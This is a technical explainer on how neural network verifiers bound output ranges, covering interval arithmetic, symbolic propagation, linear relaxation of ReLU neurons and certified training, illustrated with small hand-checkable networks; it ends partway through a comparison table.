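# Tracing how inputs influence a neural network's output, and what this proves about its output range

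## What does it mean for an output to depend on an input?

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns a list of input numbers into one or more output numbers. Training sets the function's constants, and in all but small networks the resulting formula is too long for a person to read. Researchers therefore study how the outputs change with the inputs. Verification researchers compute limits that an output provably never crosses while the inputs vary within stated intervals. Explanation researchers score each input for its share in a particular output. Both groups say that an output "depends" on an input, but this can mean at least four different things, some of which can be true of a network while others are false.

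### Networks, regions and ranges

A feed-forward network computes in layers. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer by a matrix of weights, a list of constants and an activation function. The layer multiplies its inputs by the matrix, adds the constants and applies the activation function to each resulting number. This gives the value of each neuron in the layer, and the next layer takes these values as its inputs. One of the most popular activation functions is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). A ReLU neuron is on when z is positive and off otherwise.

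As long as no neuron switches between on and off, a ReLU network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. The gradient consists of the coefficients in that sum. Each coefficient is the rate at which the output changes when only the corresponding input changes slightly.

The input region is the set of inputs under study, usually a box that gives each input variable a lower and an upper limit. The output range is the set of output values for inputs in that region. A sound bound is a computed limit that the output never crosses for any input in the region, though it may be loose. A verifier is a program that proves a statement about the outputs for all inputs in a region, or finds a counterexample.

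### Two networks small enough to check by hand

Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, introduced a verifier named ReluVal with a toy example from aviation. The input x is the distance to an intruding aircraft, y is the angle of its approach, and the output is a steering angle. The input region is x in [4, 6] and y in [1, 5]. The network, here f, has two hidden neurons and outputs their difference:

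f(x, y) = ReLU(2x + 3y) − ReLU(x + y)

Over this region 2x + 3y is at least 11 and x + y is at least 5, so both neurons are always on and f equals x + 2y. Its true output range is [6, 16], with the minimum at (4, 1) and the maximum at (6, 5). The example's safety property requires the steering angle to stay at or below 20. An upper bound of 20 is sound but loose, 16 is exact, and 15 is not sound because the output at (6, 5) is 16.

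Bollig's notes contain a network that computes the larger of two numbers as ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y). On the region above y is always positive, so the last neuron is always off. Without it, the network is

g(x, y) = ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y)

When x is the larger input, the sum is (x − y) + y = x. When y is larger, the left-hand neuron is off and the sum is y. So g equals max(x, y) on the region, and its true output range is [4, 6]. The input y exceeds x only in the triangle with corners (4, 4), (4, 5) and (5, 5), which fills one sixteenth of the box.

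### Four claims about one input

Someone who says that the output depends on y may mean that:

- a chain of nonzero weights leads from y to the output;
- the gradient in y is not zero at some particular point, such as (5, 3);
- the output changes somewhere in the input region when y moves and x stays put;
- the output responds to y on average over a set of data.

If we change the weight on f's second neuron from −1 to −3, the output over the region becomes (2x + 3y) − 3(x + y) = −x. The output there no longer depends on y, even though every connection from y is still in place.

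| Claim about y | f | g | f with the altered weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a chain of nonzero weights lead to the output? | yes | yes | yes |
| Gradient in y at (5, 3) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest change in the output when only y moves | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Average gradient in y, with data spread evenly over the region | 2 | 1/16 | 0 |

All three networks have a path from the input to the output, but they differ on everything else in the table, so knowing that a path exists doesn't help us fill in the rest.

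### What the weights can and cannot settle

If no path of nonzero weights leads from an input to the output, the output cannot respond to that input anywhere. But even when a path exists, the output may not respond. In the altered f, y reaches the output by two paths, which cancel because they contribute +3 and −3 per unit of y. In Bollig's three-neuron network, the path through ReLU(−y) contributes nothing when y is positive, because that neuron is then off.

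Cancellation also limits programs that trace dependence automatically. *Sparser, Better, Faster, Stronger* (Hill and Dalle, 2025) describes one that finds which derivatives in a large table must be zero, so that other software can save work on them. The program labels each input with its own name and carries sets of names through the calculation. When an operation combines two numbers, the result receives the names attached to each argument that affects it. A global trace counts an argument if it affects the result for at least some values. A local trace counts it only if it affects the result at the current values, so for max(a, b) it keeps just the names attached to the larger argument.

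Working through the local trace of g by hand at (5, 3) gives {x, y} for ReLU(x − y), {y} for ReLU(y), and {x, y} for the sum, but the true gradient in y at that point is −1 + 1 = 0. If the programmer had written the same function as the single operation max(x, y), the trace would have given {x}, which is right. The result therefore depends on how the function is written. Hill and Dalle acknowledge that their sets are "blind to accidental cancellations", but this does little harm for their purpose, because an extra name adds some computing time, while a missing one could lead to wrong derivatives. As with a sound bound, the errors go in the safe direction. An input missing from the set is proven to have no effect, though an input in the set may have none either.

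The sizes of the weights do not reliably show dependence either. *NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2020) lists two well-known measures based on them. Garson's method, from 1991, multiplies the absolute values of the weights along each path from an input, adds up the products and scales the totals against those of the other inputs. Olden's method, from 2004, keeps the signs and skips the scaling. On the altered f, Garson's method gives y a share of 6/11 and x only 5/11, although y has no effect on the output. On g, Olden's method gives y a score of −1 + 1 = 0, although y alone determines the output at (4, 5). *NeuralSens* criticizes both methods for using only connection weights. They ignore the input values, which determine which units are on or off.

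There are strong reasons to expect that no fast method can always tell from a network's weights whether its output depends on its input. *Property Testing of Computational Networks* (2025) contains a proof that it is NP-hard to decide whether a ReLU network with one hidden layer computes the constant zero function, that is, whether its output varies at all. No algorithm can solve every such case in time polynomial in the network's size unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Verification means deciding whether all inputs from a given set, typically a box or a ball, lead to outputs in another given set. In *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved that this is also hard in the worst case, even with one hidden layer and a single output, for every input region that has some width in all directions. Bollig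 shows that the problem is decidable for ReLU networks, so an algorithm can always reach the answer eventually. These hardness results concern the worst case, so some methods may still do well on many networks people actually train.

### One point and a whole region

At (5, 3), the gradient of g with respect to y is zero. At (4, 5) it is 1, and lowering y from 5 to 4 lowers the output from 5 to 4. Checking only (5, 3) would miss this dependence. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give a single-input example in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Their function, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though increasing x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. They consider this a basic defect of using the gradient alone as an influence score, a number for how much one input contributed to the output.

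We can still draw conclusions about a neighbourhood from a zero gradient if we know how far away the nearest switch is. At (5, 3) the difference x − y is 2, and moving each input by at most 1 changes that difference by at most 2. So ReLU(x − y) stays on, or just reaches zero at a corner, throughout the smaller box x in [4, 6], y in [2, 4], and g provably does not depend on y within that box. *Specification-Aware Sparse Differentiation* (2026) gives a similar radius for sparsemax, a smoothed maximum in which only arguments above a threshold affect the result. The radius depends on the gap between each value and the threshold, and on a limit on how fast the values can change. Software can reuse the set of active inputs found at one point anywhere within that radius.

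Over a whole region, the output depends on y if the region contains two points with the same x and different outputs. One such pair proves dependence, as (4, 4) and (4, 5) do for g. Independence is harder to prove because it is a claim about every pair of points with the same x, and no number of tests can establish that. A sound upper bound on how much y can change the output proves independence over the region if the bound is zero for every value of x. A bound above zero is inconclusive because it may be loose.

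A network's numerical output can also depend on an input when the decision based on that output does not. Bollig's examples of properties to verify include a fairness condition for a network that grants loans. It requires the network to put any two applicants in the region in the same class if they differ only in sensitive features such as gender. The raw outputs for the two may differ, as long as the decision does not. In the aviation example, f varies by 10 over the region, but the verdict "at most 20" never changes, so that verdict depends on neither x nor y.

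### Averages over data

Ecologists who began using neural networks in the 1990s to predict things like fish abundance or nest sites from habitat features wanted to know which features mattered. In *Methodological Issues in Building, Training, and Testing Artificial Neural Networks*, Özesmi, Özesmi and Tan describe a common procedure, which is to vary one input over its typical range while keeping the others constant. They warn that the result depends on the values chosen for the other inputs. In g, for example, moving y from 1 to 5 raises the output by 1 when x is 4, by 0.5 when x is 4.5, and not at all when x is at its midpoint, 5. Someone who tested only the midpoint, which seems the natural choice, would conclude that y is irrelevant. Özesmi and colleagues recommend repeating the procedure with the other inputs at their minimum, first quartile, median, third quartile and maximum.

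Pizarroso and colleagues raise a different objection, that such a procedure may examine combinations of inputs that the training data do not contain. They prefer to compute the gradient at each real data point and then summarise the results. On g, with data spread evenly over the box, the average gradient in y is 1/16. Ten points sampled from such data have a better than even chance of all missing the triangle, in which case their average is exactly zero. If real intruders never produce a y larger than x, the average is zero for any sample size.

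The average slope can also be zero when an input has a large effect. The function |y − 3|, which two ReLU neurons can compute, has slope −1 below 3 and +1 above it. Over y in [1, 5], its average slope is zero, but its output ranges from 0 to 2. *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks* (2023) therefore treats an input as unrelated to the output only if both the mean and the standard deviation of the gradient are close to zero.

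Whether the triangle in g should count depends on the purpose of the analysis, so mathematics alone can't settle it. It must count in a safety proof, because a single bad input there is a failure. In a description of how the network usually behaves, it is arguably a distraction if no real input ever falls there.

### Where the question comes from

The study of proven limits grew out of interval analysis, which computes with ranges of numbers instead of single numbers. The mathematician Ramon Moore set it out in a 1966 book. In 1994 Sebastian Thrun, at the University of Bonn, applied a form of interval analysis to trained networks to extract if-then rules that people could read, and tried the method on a robot arm. The ecologists' sensitivity analysis developed largely separately and used gradients and data rather than guarantees.

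*Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) presented Neurify, a faster verifier from the team behind ReluVal, and suggested that estimating tight output bounds "can also help improve the explainability of neural networks". The paper repeated the idea at the end of its introduction, citing three earlier works on explanation, but did not return to it. Its experiments measured how tight the bounds were, how fast Neurify ran and how many safety properties it could settle, but did not use the bounds to explain decisions.

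One of the three works they cited concerns the influence of training examples, which is a different question from the influence of inputs. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) separates the two as "data attribution" and "feature attribution". For inputs, the 2018 proposal remains a testable conjecture. A test would examine whether a tight, proven limit on a network's output helps anyone understand why the network behaves as it does, and whether it adds anything to a score computed from examples.

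## Why does tracking each neuron's range separately overstate the output range?

The simplest way to bound a network's output, called interval bound propagation (IBP), is to run the network on intervals instead of numbers. Each input is given a lower and an upper limit, each layer uses the intervals it receives to compute intervals for its neurons, and the last layer gives a range for the output. This range always contains every output the network can produce from inputs within those limits, but it is often too wide to prove anything useful.

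### The rules of interval arithmetic

Suppose a neuron computes the weighted sum z = w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ + b, where each aᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ. A term with a positive weight is largest when aᵢ = uᵢ, and a term with a negative weight is largest when aᵢ = lᵢ. The two kinds of weight therefore need separate sums:

- lower limit of z = b + (sum of wᵢlᵢ over positive weights) + (sum of wᵢuᵢ over negative weights)
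- upper limit of z = b + (sum of wᵢuᵢ over positive weights) + (sum of wᵢlᵢ over negative weights)

ReLU never decreases as its argument grows, so it turns the interval [l, u] into [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)].

The final interval contains the true output range. Any input in the region has coordinates that lie in the input intervals. If all the values in one layer lie in their intervals, every term of a weighted sum in the next layer lies between its own smallest and largest value, so the sum lies between the two limits above. ReLU preserves the order of numbers, so applying it to the sum and both limits keeps the sum between them. The same argument applies to each layer up to the output, so the final interval contains the output for every input in the region.

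Computer rounding can invalidate this proof by moving a limit inwards. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem in ReluVal by always rounding lower limits down and upper limits up. They found that some counterexamples from Reluplex, an earlier verifier, were false alarms caused by rounding.

### Where the extra width comes from

For f, x is in [4, 6] and y is in [1, 5]. The hidden neuron 2x + 3y has the range [11, 27], and x + y has the range [5, 11]. Both ranges are positive, so ReLU changes nothing. The output is the first neuron minus the second, so its computed range is [11 − 11, 27 − 5] = [0, 22]. The true range is [6, 16]. The steering angle therefore does stay at or below 20, as the safety property requires, but the computed upper bound of 22 can't prove it.

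For the output to reach 22, the left neuron would have to be 27 while the right one was 5. The left neuron is 27 only at x = 6 and y = 5, and the right one is 5 only at x = 4 and y = 1, so the intruder would have to be at two distances and two angles at once.

In g, the difference x − y has the range [−1, 5]. Its neuron is unstable, meaning it is on for some inputs in the region and off for others, and ReLU cuts the interval to [0, 5]. Adding ReLU(y), which has the range [1, 5], gives [1, 10], but the true output range is [4, 6]. An output of 10 is impossible because y would have to be 1 in one neuron and 5 in the other.

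The hidden neurons' intervals were exact in both networks. The overstatement, known as the dependency problem, arose only when the calculation combined neurons that share inputs as if they varied independently.

Tracking the ranges separately can also make an input seem to affect the output when it doesn't. If the weight on f's second neuron is −3 again, the output is −x, so with x fixed at 5 it is −5 for every y. Interval arithmetic gives [13, 25] and [6, 10] for the hidden neurons and [13 − 30, 25 − 18] = [−17, 7] for the output. Someone who used the width of that interval to measure the influence of y would get 24 instead of zero.

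The dependency problem is as old as interval analysis. Ramon Moore introduced the method in 1959 to control the errors that inputs, rounding and approximation bring into a computation, according to *Introduction to Interval Analysis* (Caprani, Madsen and Nielsen, 2002). *Interval Analysis: Theory and Applications* (Alefeld and Mayer, 2000) credits an earlier paper by Sunaga with several of the main ideas, but that paper drew little attention until Moore's book appeared.

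In interval arithmetic, [1, 2] − [1, 2] is [−1, 1], although any number minus itself is zero. The result also depends on how we write the formula. Caprani and colleagues show that [1, 2] × ([1, 2] − [1, 2]) gives [−2, 2], while multiplying out the bracket first gives [−3, 3]. Likewise, if we write g as the single operation max(x, y), interval arithmetic returns the exact range, [max(4, 1), max(6, 5)] = [4, 6]. Hill and Dalle's dependence tracing had the same weakness on the same function.

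### Why depth makes it worse

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller et al., 2023) gives an exact account of the overstatement for networks without activation functions. The account also applies to f on our region, because both neurons are always on there. The first layer's weights form a matrix W₁ with rows (2, 3) and (1, 1), and the second layer's form W₂ = (1, −1). Their product is W₂W₁ = (1, 2), the coefficients of x + 2y. Since x can move 1 from its midpoint and y can move 2, the output can move 1×1 + 2×2 = 5 from its own midpoint, and the true width is 10.

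Interval arithmetic in effect drops the weights' minus signs before multiplying them. This gives |W₂||W₁| = (3, 4), so the output range has a half-width of 3×1 + 4×2 = 11 and a width of 22. The contributions of +3 and −1 that y makes along its two paths should partly cancel, but here their sizes add up to 4. Garson's influence score has the same error on this network, because Garson's method also computes totals of 3 for x and 4 for y before scaling them into shares.

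Tracking each neuron's range separately misses more cancellations with every added layer. Mao and colleagues define tightness as the true width divided by the computed width, so 1 is exact. For a two-layer linear network with random weights and 500 hidden neurons, they calculate a tightness of about 0.056, so the computed range is about 18 times too wide. The gap arises because a sum of n terms with random signs grows roughly with the square root of n, while the sum of their absolute values grows with n. For deeper networks of at least this width, they prove that tightness is at most 0.056 raised to half the number of layers. With six layers, the computed range is over 5,000 times too wide. In their experiments, tightness in untrained ReLU networks also fell exponentially with depth.

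Tracking each neuron's range separately can overstate the output range just as badly on trained networks. *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks* (Szász and Bánhelyi, 2024) reports output widths for six of them, using input intervals 0.02 wide. On a network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, tracking ranges separately gave an average width of 1,088.5, while a method that keeps track of the inputs gave 1.2. On a network with six layers of 500 neurons, the widths were 35.2 and 0.08, respectively. The shallower network had the wider intervals, but it also had about twice as many neurons per layer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

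### Cutting the region into pieces

The simplest remedy is to split the input region into smaller boxes, bound the output on each, and take the union of the results. When inputs hardly vary within a box, the neurons that share them have narrow ranges, so tracking those ranges separately adds little error.

Cutting y at 3 gives f the range [2, 16] on the lower half and [6, 20] on the upper half. The union is [2, 20], which proves the safety property. The table shows the results of cutting every input into N equal pieces.

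| Pieces per input (N) | Computed range of f | Computed range of g | Boxes with 2 inputs | Boxes with 5 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0, 22] | [1, 10] | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | [3, 19] | [2, 8] | 4 | 32 |
| 10 | [5.4, 16.6] | [3.6, 6.4] | 100 | 100,000 |
| 100 | [5.94, 16.06] | [3.96, 6.04] | 10,000 | 10 billion |
| True range | [6, 16] | [4, 6] | | |

Wang and colleagues use a theorem from interval analysis to show that the computed ranges always converge like this. Let w(X) be the width of the region's widest side. Let L be a Lipschitz constant of the interval computation, a number such that the computed output interval on any box in the region is at most L times as wide as the box's widest side. Then

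excess width ≤ 2L·w(X)/N

Each small box is at most w(X)/N wide, so its computed interval is at most L·w(X)/N wide. That interval contains at least one true output, so it can extend past either end of the true range by no more than its own width. Counting both ends gives the factor of 2. For f, L is 3 + 4 = 7 and w(X) is 4, so the theorem bounds the excess by 56/N, while the actual excess is 12/N.

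The guarantee requires every combination of pieces, which is N^d boxes for d inputs. The union printed in Wang and colleagues' paper includes only the N boxes along the diagonal of the region, so it would miss most of the region. Halving the guaranteed excess means doubling N, which multiplies the number of boxes by 2^d. The collision-avoidance networks that ReluVal was built to check have five inputs, so the factor is 32. For a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit, cutting each pixel's interval once produces about 10^236 boxes.

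Uniform cutting is therefore impractical for images. ReluVal instead cuts one input at a time, and only in boxes where the bound is still too loose. The choice of input matters even for f. Cutting x at 5 instead of y at 3 gives the bound [1, 21], which leaves the property unproved.

### Are interval bounds useless, then?

Interval bounds are loose but quick to compute. An interval pass needs only about twice the arithmetic of an ordinary pass, because it computes two limits per neuron. On Szász and Bánhelyi's largest network, it took less than a millisecond on a graphics processor. A loose bound can also be enough to answer an easy question. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) uses intervals to prove that some inputs are unnecessary for explaining a decision, and calls a slow exact solver only for the rest. It also uses the intervals to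 simplify the solver's task. Together, these two uses cut the time needed to compute explanations by up to 89%.

Another reply to the objection is that researchers can train a network so that its interval bounds become tight. A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the highest. Given a training image and a limit ε on how far each pixel may change, IBP computes an upper bound on each wrong class's score minus the right class's score. If all these bounds are below zero, no permitted change to the image can alter the decision. IBP training uses the bounds in place of the actual score differences in the loss, the quantity that training minimises, so each adjustment of the weights tends to lower the bounds.

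Networks trained with plain intervals usually end up with more provable decisions than networks trained with tighter bounding methods. Mao and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes this to the optimisation problem, which becomes harder as the bounds get tighter.

Training for tight intervals restricts what the network can compute. Mao and colleagues prove that intervals are exact for every input box in a two-layer linear network only if all paths from a given input to a given output change the output in the same direction, so that none cancel. Under this condition, in a network with ten inputs, ten outputs and no zero weights, only 19 of the 100 input-output effects can have their signs chosen freely, and those signs determine the other 81.

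Their measurements on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, fit this account. They compared IBP training with adversarial training, which uses images altered by an attack and computes no bounds. With ε at 2/255, or two steps on the usual brightness scale, the adversarially trained network classified 81.2% of unaltered images correctly and had a tightness of 0.001. The IBP-trained network had a tightness of 0.803 but an accuracy of 63.0%. At 8/255, IBP training raised tightness to 0.977, but accuracy was 42.2%, compared with 69.3% for adversarial training. The share of training images on which intervals could prove the network's decision peaked at seven layers and fell when more were added.

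Newer methods recover some of the accuracy by relying less on the interval loss. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) combines this loss with a second objective that trains the network to imitate an adversarially trained "teacher" of the same design. In the table, certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no change within ε alters the decision.

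| Images and ε | Teacher's accuracy | New network's accuracy | New network's certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.1 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 98.5% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.4% | 98.9% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.7% | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.6% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet (photographs, 200 classes), 1/255 | 46.8% | 40.1% | 28.2% |

The loss in accuracy is negligible for digits and about 20 percentage points for photographs at the larger ε. In return, the networks become easier to certify. Melis and colleagues put the teachers' certified accuracy at roughly zero, because the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images they tried within 1,000 seconds. The verifier combines tighter bounds with branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases, bounds each one, and splits further where the bounds are too loose. The certified figures therefore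 don't show what intervals alone would prove.

It is less clear how much the newer methods improve on plain IBP. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Melis and colleagues report 67.5% accuracy and 56.0% certified accuracy for plain IBP, well below their own results. At 8/255, its certified accuracy is 35.3%, only half a point below theirs. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark that supplied most of their comparison figures, found that the claimed advantage of recent methods shrinks significantly when the older ones are tuned as carefully.

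Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, compared four methods over the whole trade-off between ordinary and certified accuracy. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, each method, including plain IBP, was best at some point on that trade-off, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large ε has stalled. They also report that researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the test images. Tuning on separate images instead gave worse results in every case, so many published accuracies are probably too high.

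Training for tight intervals also produces a different network, so it doesn't help someone who needs to know how an existing one depends on its inputs. With a tightness of 0.001, like that of the adversarially trained network above, intervals are about a thousand times too wide even for inputs very close to a single image. Getting tighter bounds without retraining requires keeping track of which inputs each neuron's value came from.

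## How can bounds keep track of the inputs they depend on?

ReluVal tracks the inputs by passing formulas from layer to layer instead of numerical limits. When two neurons depend on the same input, both formulas contain it, so ReluVal can combine or cancel those terms in the next layer before computing any numbers.

### Carrying formulas through the layers

ReluVal's method, which Wang and colleagues call symbolic interval propagation, gives every neuron a lower and an upper symbolic bound. Each bound is a formula: a weighted sum of the network's inputs plus a constant. For every input in the region, the neuron's true value lies between the values of these two formulas.

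In the first layer, the weighted sum that reaches a neuron is already a formula in the inputs, so it serves as both bounds. For a neuron in a later layer with weights wᵢ and constant b:

- upper formula = b + (sum of wᵢ × upper formula of neuron i over positive weights) + (sum of wᵢ × lower formula of neuron i over negative weights)
- lower formula = the same expression with "upper" and "lower" exchanged

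To turn an upper formula into a number, the program sets each input with a positive coefficient to its upper limit and each input with a negative coefficient to its lower limit. Each input appears only once in the formula, so it can't be set to both limits.

ReLU is harder to handle because it isn't a weighted sum. There are three cases:

- If the lower formula is never negative in the region, the neuron is always on, and both formulas pass through unchanged.
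- If the upper formula is never positive, the neuron is always off, and both formulas become zero.
- Otherwise the neuron may be unstable. ReluVal replaces the lower formula with zero and the upper formula with the largest value it reaches, though it keeps an upper formula that never drops below zero.

In f, both hidden neurons are always on, so their formulas, 2x + 3y and x + y, pass through ReLU unchanged. The output is (2x + 3y) − (x + y) = x + 2y, which ranges from 4 + 2 = 6 to 6 + 10 = 16. This is the true output range, and it proves the safety property without cutting the region.

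On g, the method computes the same range as plain intervals, [1, 10]. The first neuron receives x − y, which ranges from −1 to 5, so ReluVal replaces the formula with the interval [0, 5]. Adding y gives a lower formula of y, which is at least 1, and an upper formula of y + 5, which is at most 10. ReluVal could not have kept x − y as the upper formula, because at (4, 5) it equals −1, which is below the neuron's output of 0.

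Symbolic bounds are never wider than plain interval bounds, and they are exact in a network of any depth if no neuron is unstable. Unstable neurons cause all the remaining overestimation, so later methods differ mainly in how they treat these neurons.

### Enclosing an unstable neuron between two lines

Linear relaxation replaces a nonlinear neuron with two straight lines that enclose it. Suppose the number z that reaches a ReLU neuron lies between a negative limit l and a positive limit u. ReLU(z) is 0 at z = l and u at z = u. The straight line through those two points lies above ReLU everywhere in between, and a parallel line through the origin lies below it:

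u/(u − l) × z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) × (z − l)

Wang and colleagues use these lines in Neurify. If z is a formula in the inputs, both lines are too, which preserves the connection to the inputs. An earlier verifier, published by Ehlers in 2017, also enclosed ReLU neurons between lines, but it computed l and u with plain intervals, which often made the range between them much too wide.

The upper line is furthest from ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is −lu/(u − l). The lower line has its largest gap, of the same size, at both l and u. No other pair of bounding lines has a smaller maximum gap. An upper line must be at least 0 at l and at least u at u, so at z = 0 it can't pass below the line joining (l, 0) and (u, u). A lower line can't be above 0 at z = 0, so reducing this one's gap at either end would increase it at the other.

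For the first neuron in g, l = −1 and u = 5. The slope is 5/6, and the largest gap is also 5/6, while ReluVal's constant upper bound of 5 can be off by as much as 5. Adding y to the two lines gives

- lower formula: 5/6 × (x − y) + y = 5x/6 + y/6, which is smallest at (4, 1), where it equals 3.5
- upper formula: 5/6 × (x − y + 1) + y = 5x/6 + y/6 + 5/6, which is largest at (6, 5), where it equals about 6.67

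The computed range shrinks from [1, 10] to [3.5, 6.67], and the true range is [4, 6].

In deeper layers, a neuron's lower and upper formulas usually differ. Neurify then computes separate limits for each formula and relaxes each with its own line. For example, the lower formula may be negative everywhere while the upper one crosses zero.

Minimising the largest gap doesn't always give the best output bound. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 lies below ReLU and gives g the lower formula αx + (1 − α)y, whose minimum over the box is 1 + 3α. Neurify's slope of 5/6 gives 3.5, but a slope of 1 gives 4, which is exact. The verifiers CROWN, presented in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), and DeepPoly, published in 2019, set the slope for each neuron separately. They use 1 if u is at least −l and 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between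 the line and ReLU. For g, both use a slope of 1 and get [4, 6.67]. CROWN also encloses smooth activation functions, such as tanh and sigmoid, between lines.

Later verifiers tune α by gradient descent, the method also used to train networks. Every value of α between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so the search can stop at any time without invalidating the proof.

### Splitting a neuron into its on and off cases

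We can avoid relaxing a neuron by considering its on and off cases separately. When the first neuron in g is on, the output is x, which lies in [4, 6]. When it is off, the output is y and x − y ≤ 0, so y is at least x, which is at least 4. The output therefore lies in [4, 5]. The union of the two intervals is exactly [4, 6].

The second case works only if the program keeps the condition x − y ≤ 0. Over the whole box, y can be as small as 1, so without the condition the lower bound would fall back to 1. But the part of the box where the condition holds is a triangle, so setting each input to one of its limits is no longer enough to find the bound. Neurify passes the formulas and the split conditions to a linear solver, a program that finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints.

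Neurify first tries to prove a property with relaxation alone. If the solver finds an input that seems to violate the property, Neurify runs the real network on that input. If the violation is real, the property is disproved. Otherwise, Neurify splits the unstable neuron with the largest output gradient and tries again. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) contrasts this with ReluVal's method of splitting the input intervals, which is impractical for images.

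With n unstable neurons, splitting all of them removes the overestimation but can produce 2ⁿ cases. Since each case may need many solver calls, newer verifiers often don't use a solver. In g's off case, x − y is never positive, so adding it to the output y never raises the value. The sum is y + (x − y) = x, so its minimum over the box, 4, is a lower bound on y, the same one the solver would find. In general, the verifier adds a nonnegative multiple of the split condition, and gradient descent can find a good multiple.

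### Where formulas still lose track

With more than one hidden layer, symbolic bounds can have a dependency problem of their own. Kouvaros, Brückner and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Back-Substitution in Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, give a worked example from which we can take a small network, here h. Its inputs a and b both lie in [−1, 1]. The first layer computes

p = ReLU(a + b) and q = ReLU(a − b)

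and the second layer and output compute

h(a, b) = ReLU(p + q) + ReLU(p − q)

The true output range is [0, 4]. Both first-layer neurons are unstable, with limits −2 and 2. Suppose we bound each neuron above by the usual line and below by zero. Then the upper formula is (a + b)/2 + 1 for p and (a − b)/2 + 1 for q, and both lower formulas are zero.

Because p and q are never negative, the neuron that receives p + q is always active, and its upper formula is a + 2. The other neuron receives p − q, which lies in [−2, 2]. To bound p − q from above, the forward pass uses the upper formula for p and the lower formula for q. It then applies the upper line for ReLU, which gives (a + b)/4 + 3/2. The two neurons' upper formulas add up to 5a/4 + b/4 + 7/2, which reaches 5 at a = b = 1.

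This bound is too loose partly because it replaces q with its upper formula in p + q and with its lower formula in p − q. The inputs a and b must now have the same values in both terms, but the relaxed neuron q can still take a different value in each. Researchers have found at least three ways to avoid this.

**Backward substitution** postpones the choice of a formula for q. CROWN and DeepPoly start with the output written in terms of the last hidden layer. They replace each neuron in that layer with a line in terms of the layer before, and repeat this back to the inputs. For h, the upper bound in terms of the first layer is (p + q) + (p − q)/2 + 1 = 3p/2 + q/2 + 1. The two q terms combine into one, with coefficient 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. The program replaces p and q with their upper formulas only after this step, which gives a + b/2 + 3 and an upper bound of 4.5.

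The method takes more computation than a forward pass. A program can't draw the lines for a neuron until it has the neuron's limits l and u, so it must run a separate backward pass for every layer. The total computation therefore grows with the square of the number of layers, as *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) points out.

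**Shared noise symbols** give each relaxation error a name. This technique comes from affine arithmetic, an extension of interval arithmetic. With Neurify's parallel lines, p lies in a strip between (a + b)/2 and (a + b)/2 + 1, so we can write it as

p = (a + b)/2 + 1/2 + e₁/2

where e₁ is an unknown number between −1 and 1. Similarly, q contains its own symbol e₂. Every later neuron that uses q carries the same e₂, so errors can cancel just as inputs do. The set of values that such expressions describe is a zonotope, a shape that is symmetric about its centre. One forward pass is enough, but each unstable neuron adds a symbol, and the two lines must be parallel. This rules out a lower line of zero, which suits h well. The computed range is [−1.25, 4.5], although h is a sum of two ReLUs and can't be negative.

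The tightness of the bounds also depends on how new symbols are introduced. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which an unstable neuron becomes a plain interval with a new symbol and loses its links to earlier symbols. With four possible input points, the neuron's true range is [0, 2]. Plain intervals and the zonotope both give [0, 3], while a polyhedron, which can have any number of linear constraints, gives the exact range. The zonotope is still tighter than plain intervals for the other neuron in the layer, which is stable. Salman and colleagues report that the verifier DeepZ, which keeps the links by using parallel lines, significantly outperforms an earlier zonotope verifier with a looser rule.

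**Fresh variables** are a compromise for selected neurons. The program stores the formulas for q but treats q as another input. The upper formula for h is then 3(a + b)/4 + 5/2 + q/2, and replacing q with its upper formula at the end gives 4.5. Using a fresh variable for p instead would give 5, the same as using none, because p has a positive sign in both terms and nothing cancels.

A single forward pass is again enough, and the lines needn't be parallel. However, a fresh variable hides the older variables in its formula, which can prevent them from cancelling later. In *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification*, Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz (2022) found that using too many fresh variables on a collision-avoidance network made its output bounds significantly looser. Their verifier, DPNeurifyFV, limits the share of neurons in each layer that can receive a fresh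 variable and prioritizes unstable neurons with wide ranges.

| Method | Computed range of h | Main loss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | [0, 6] | all links to the inputs | two numbers per neuron |
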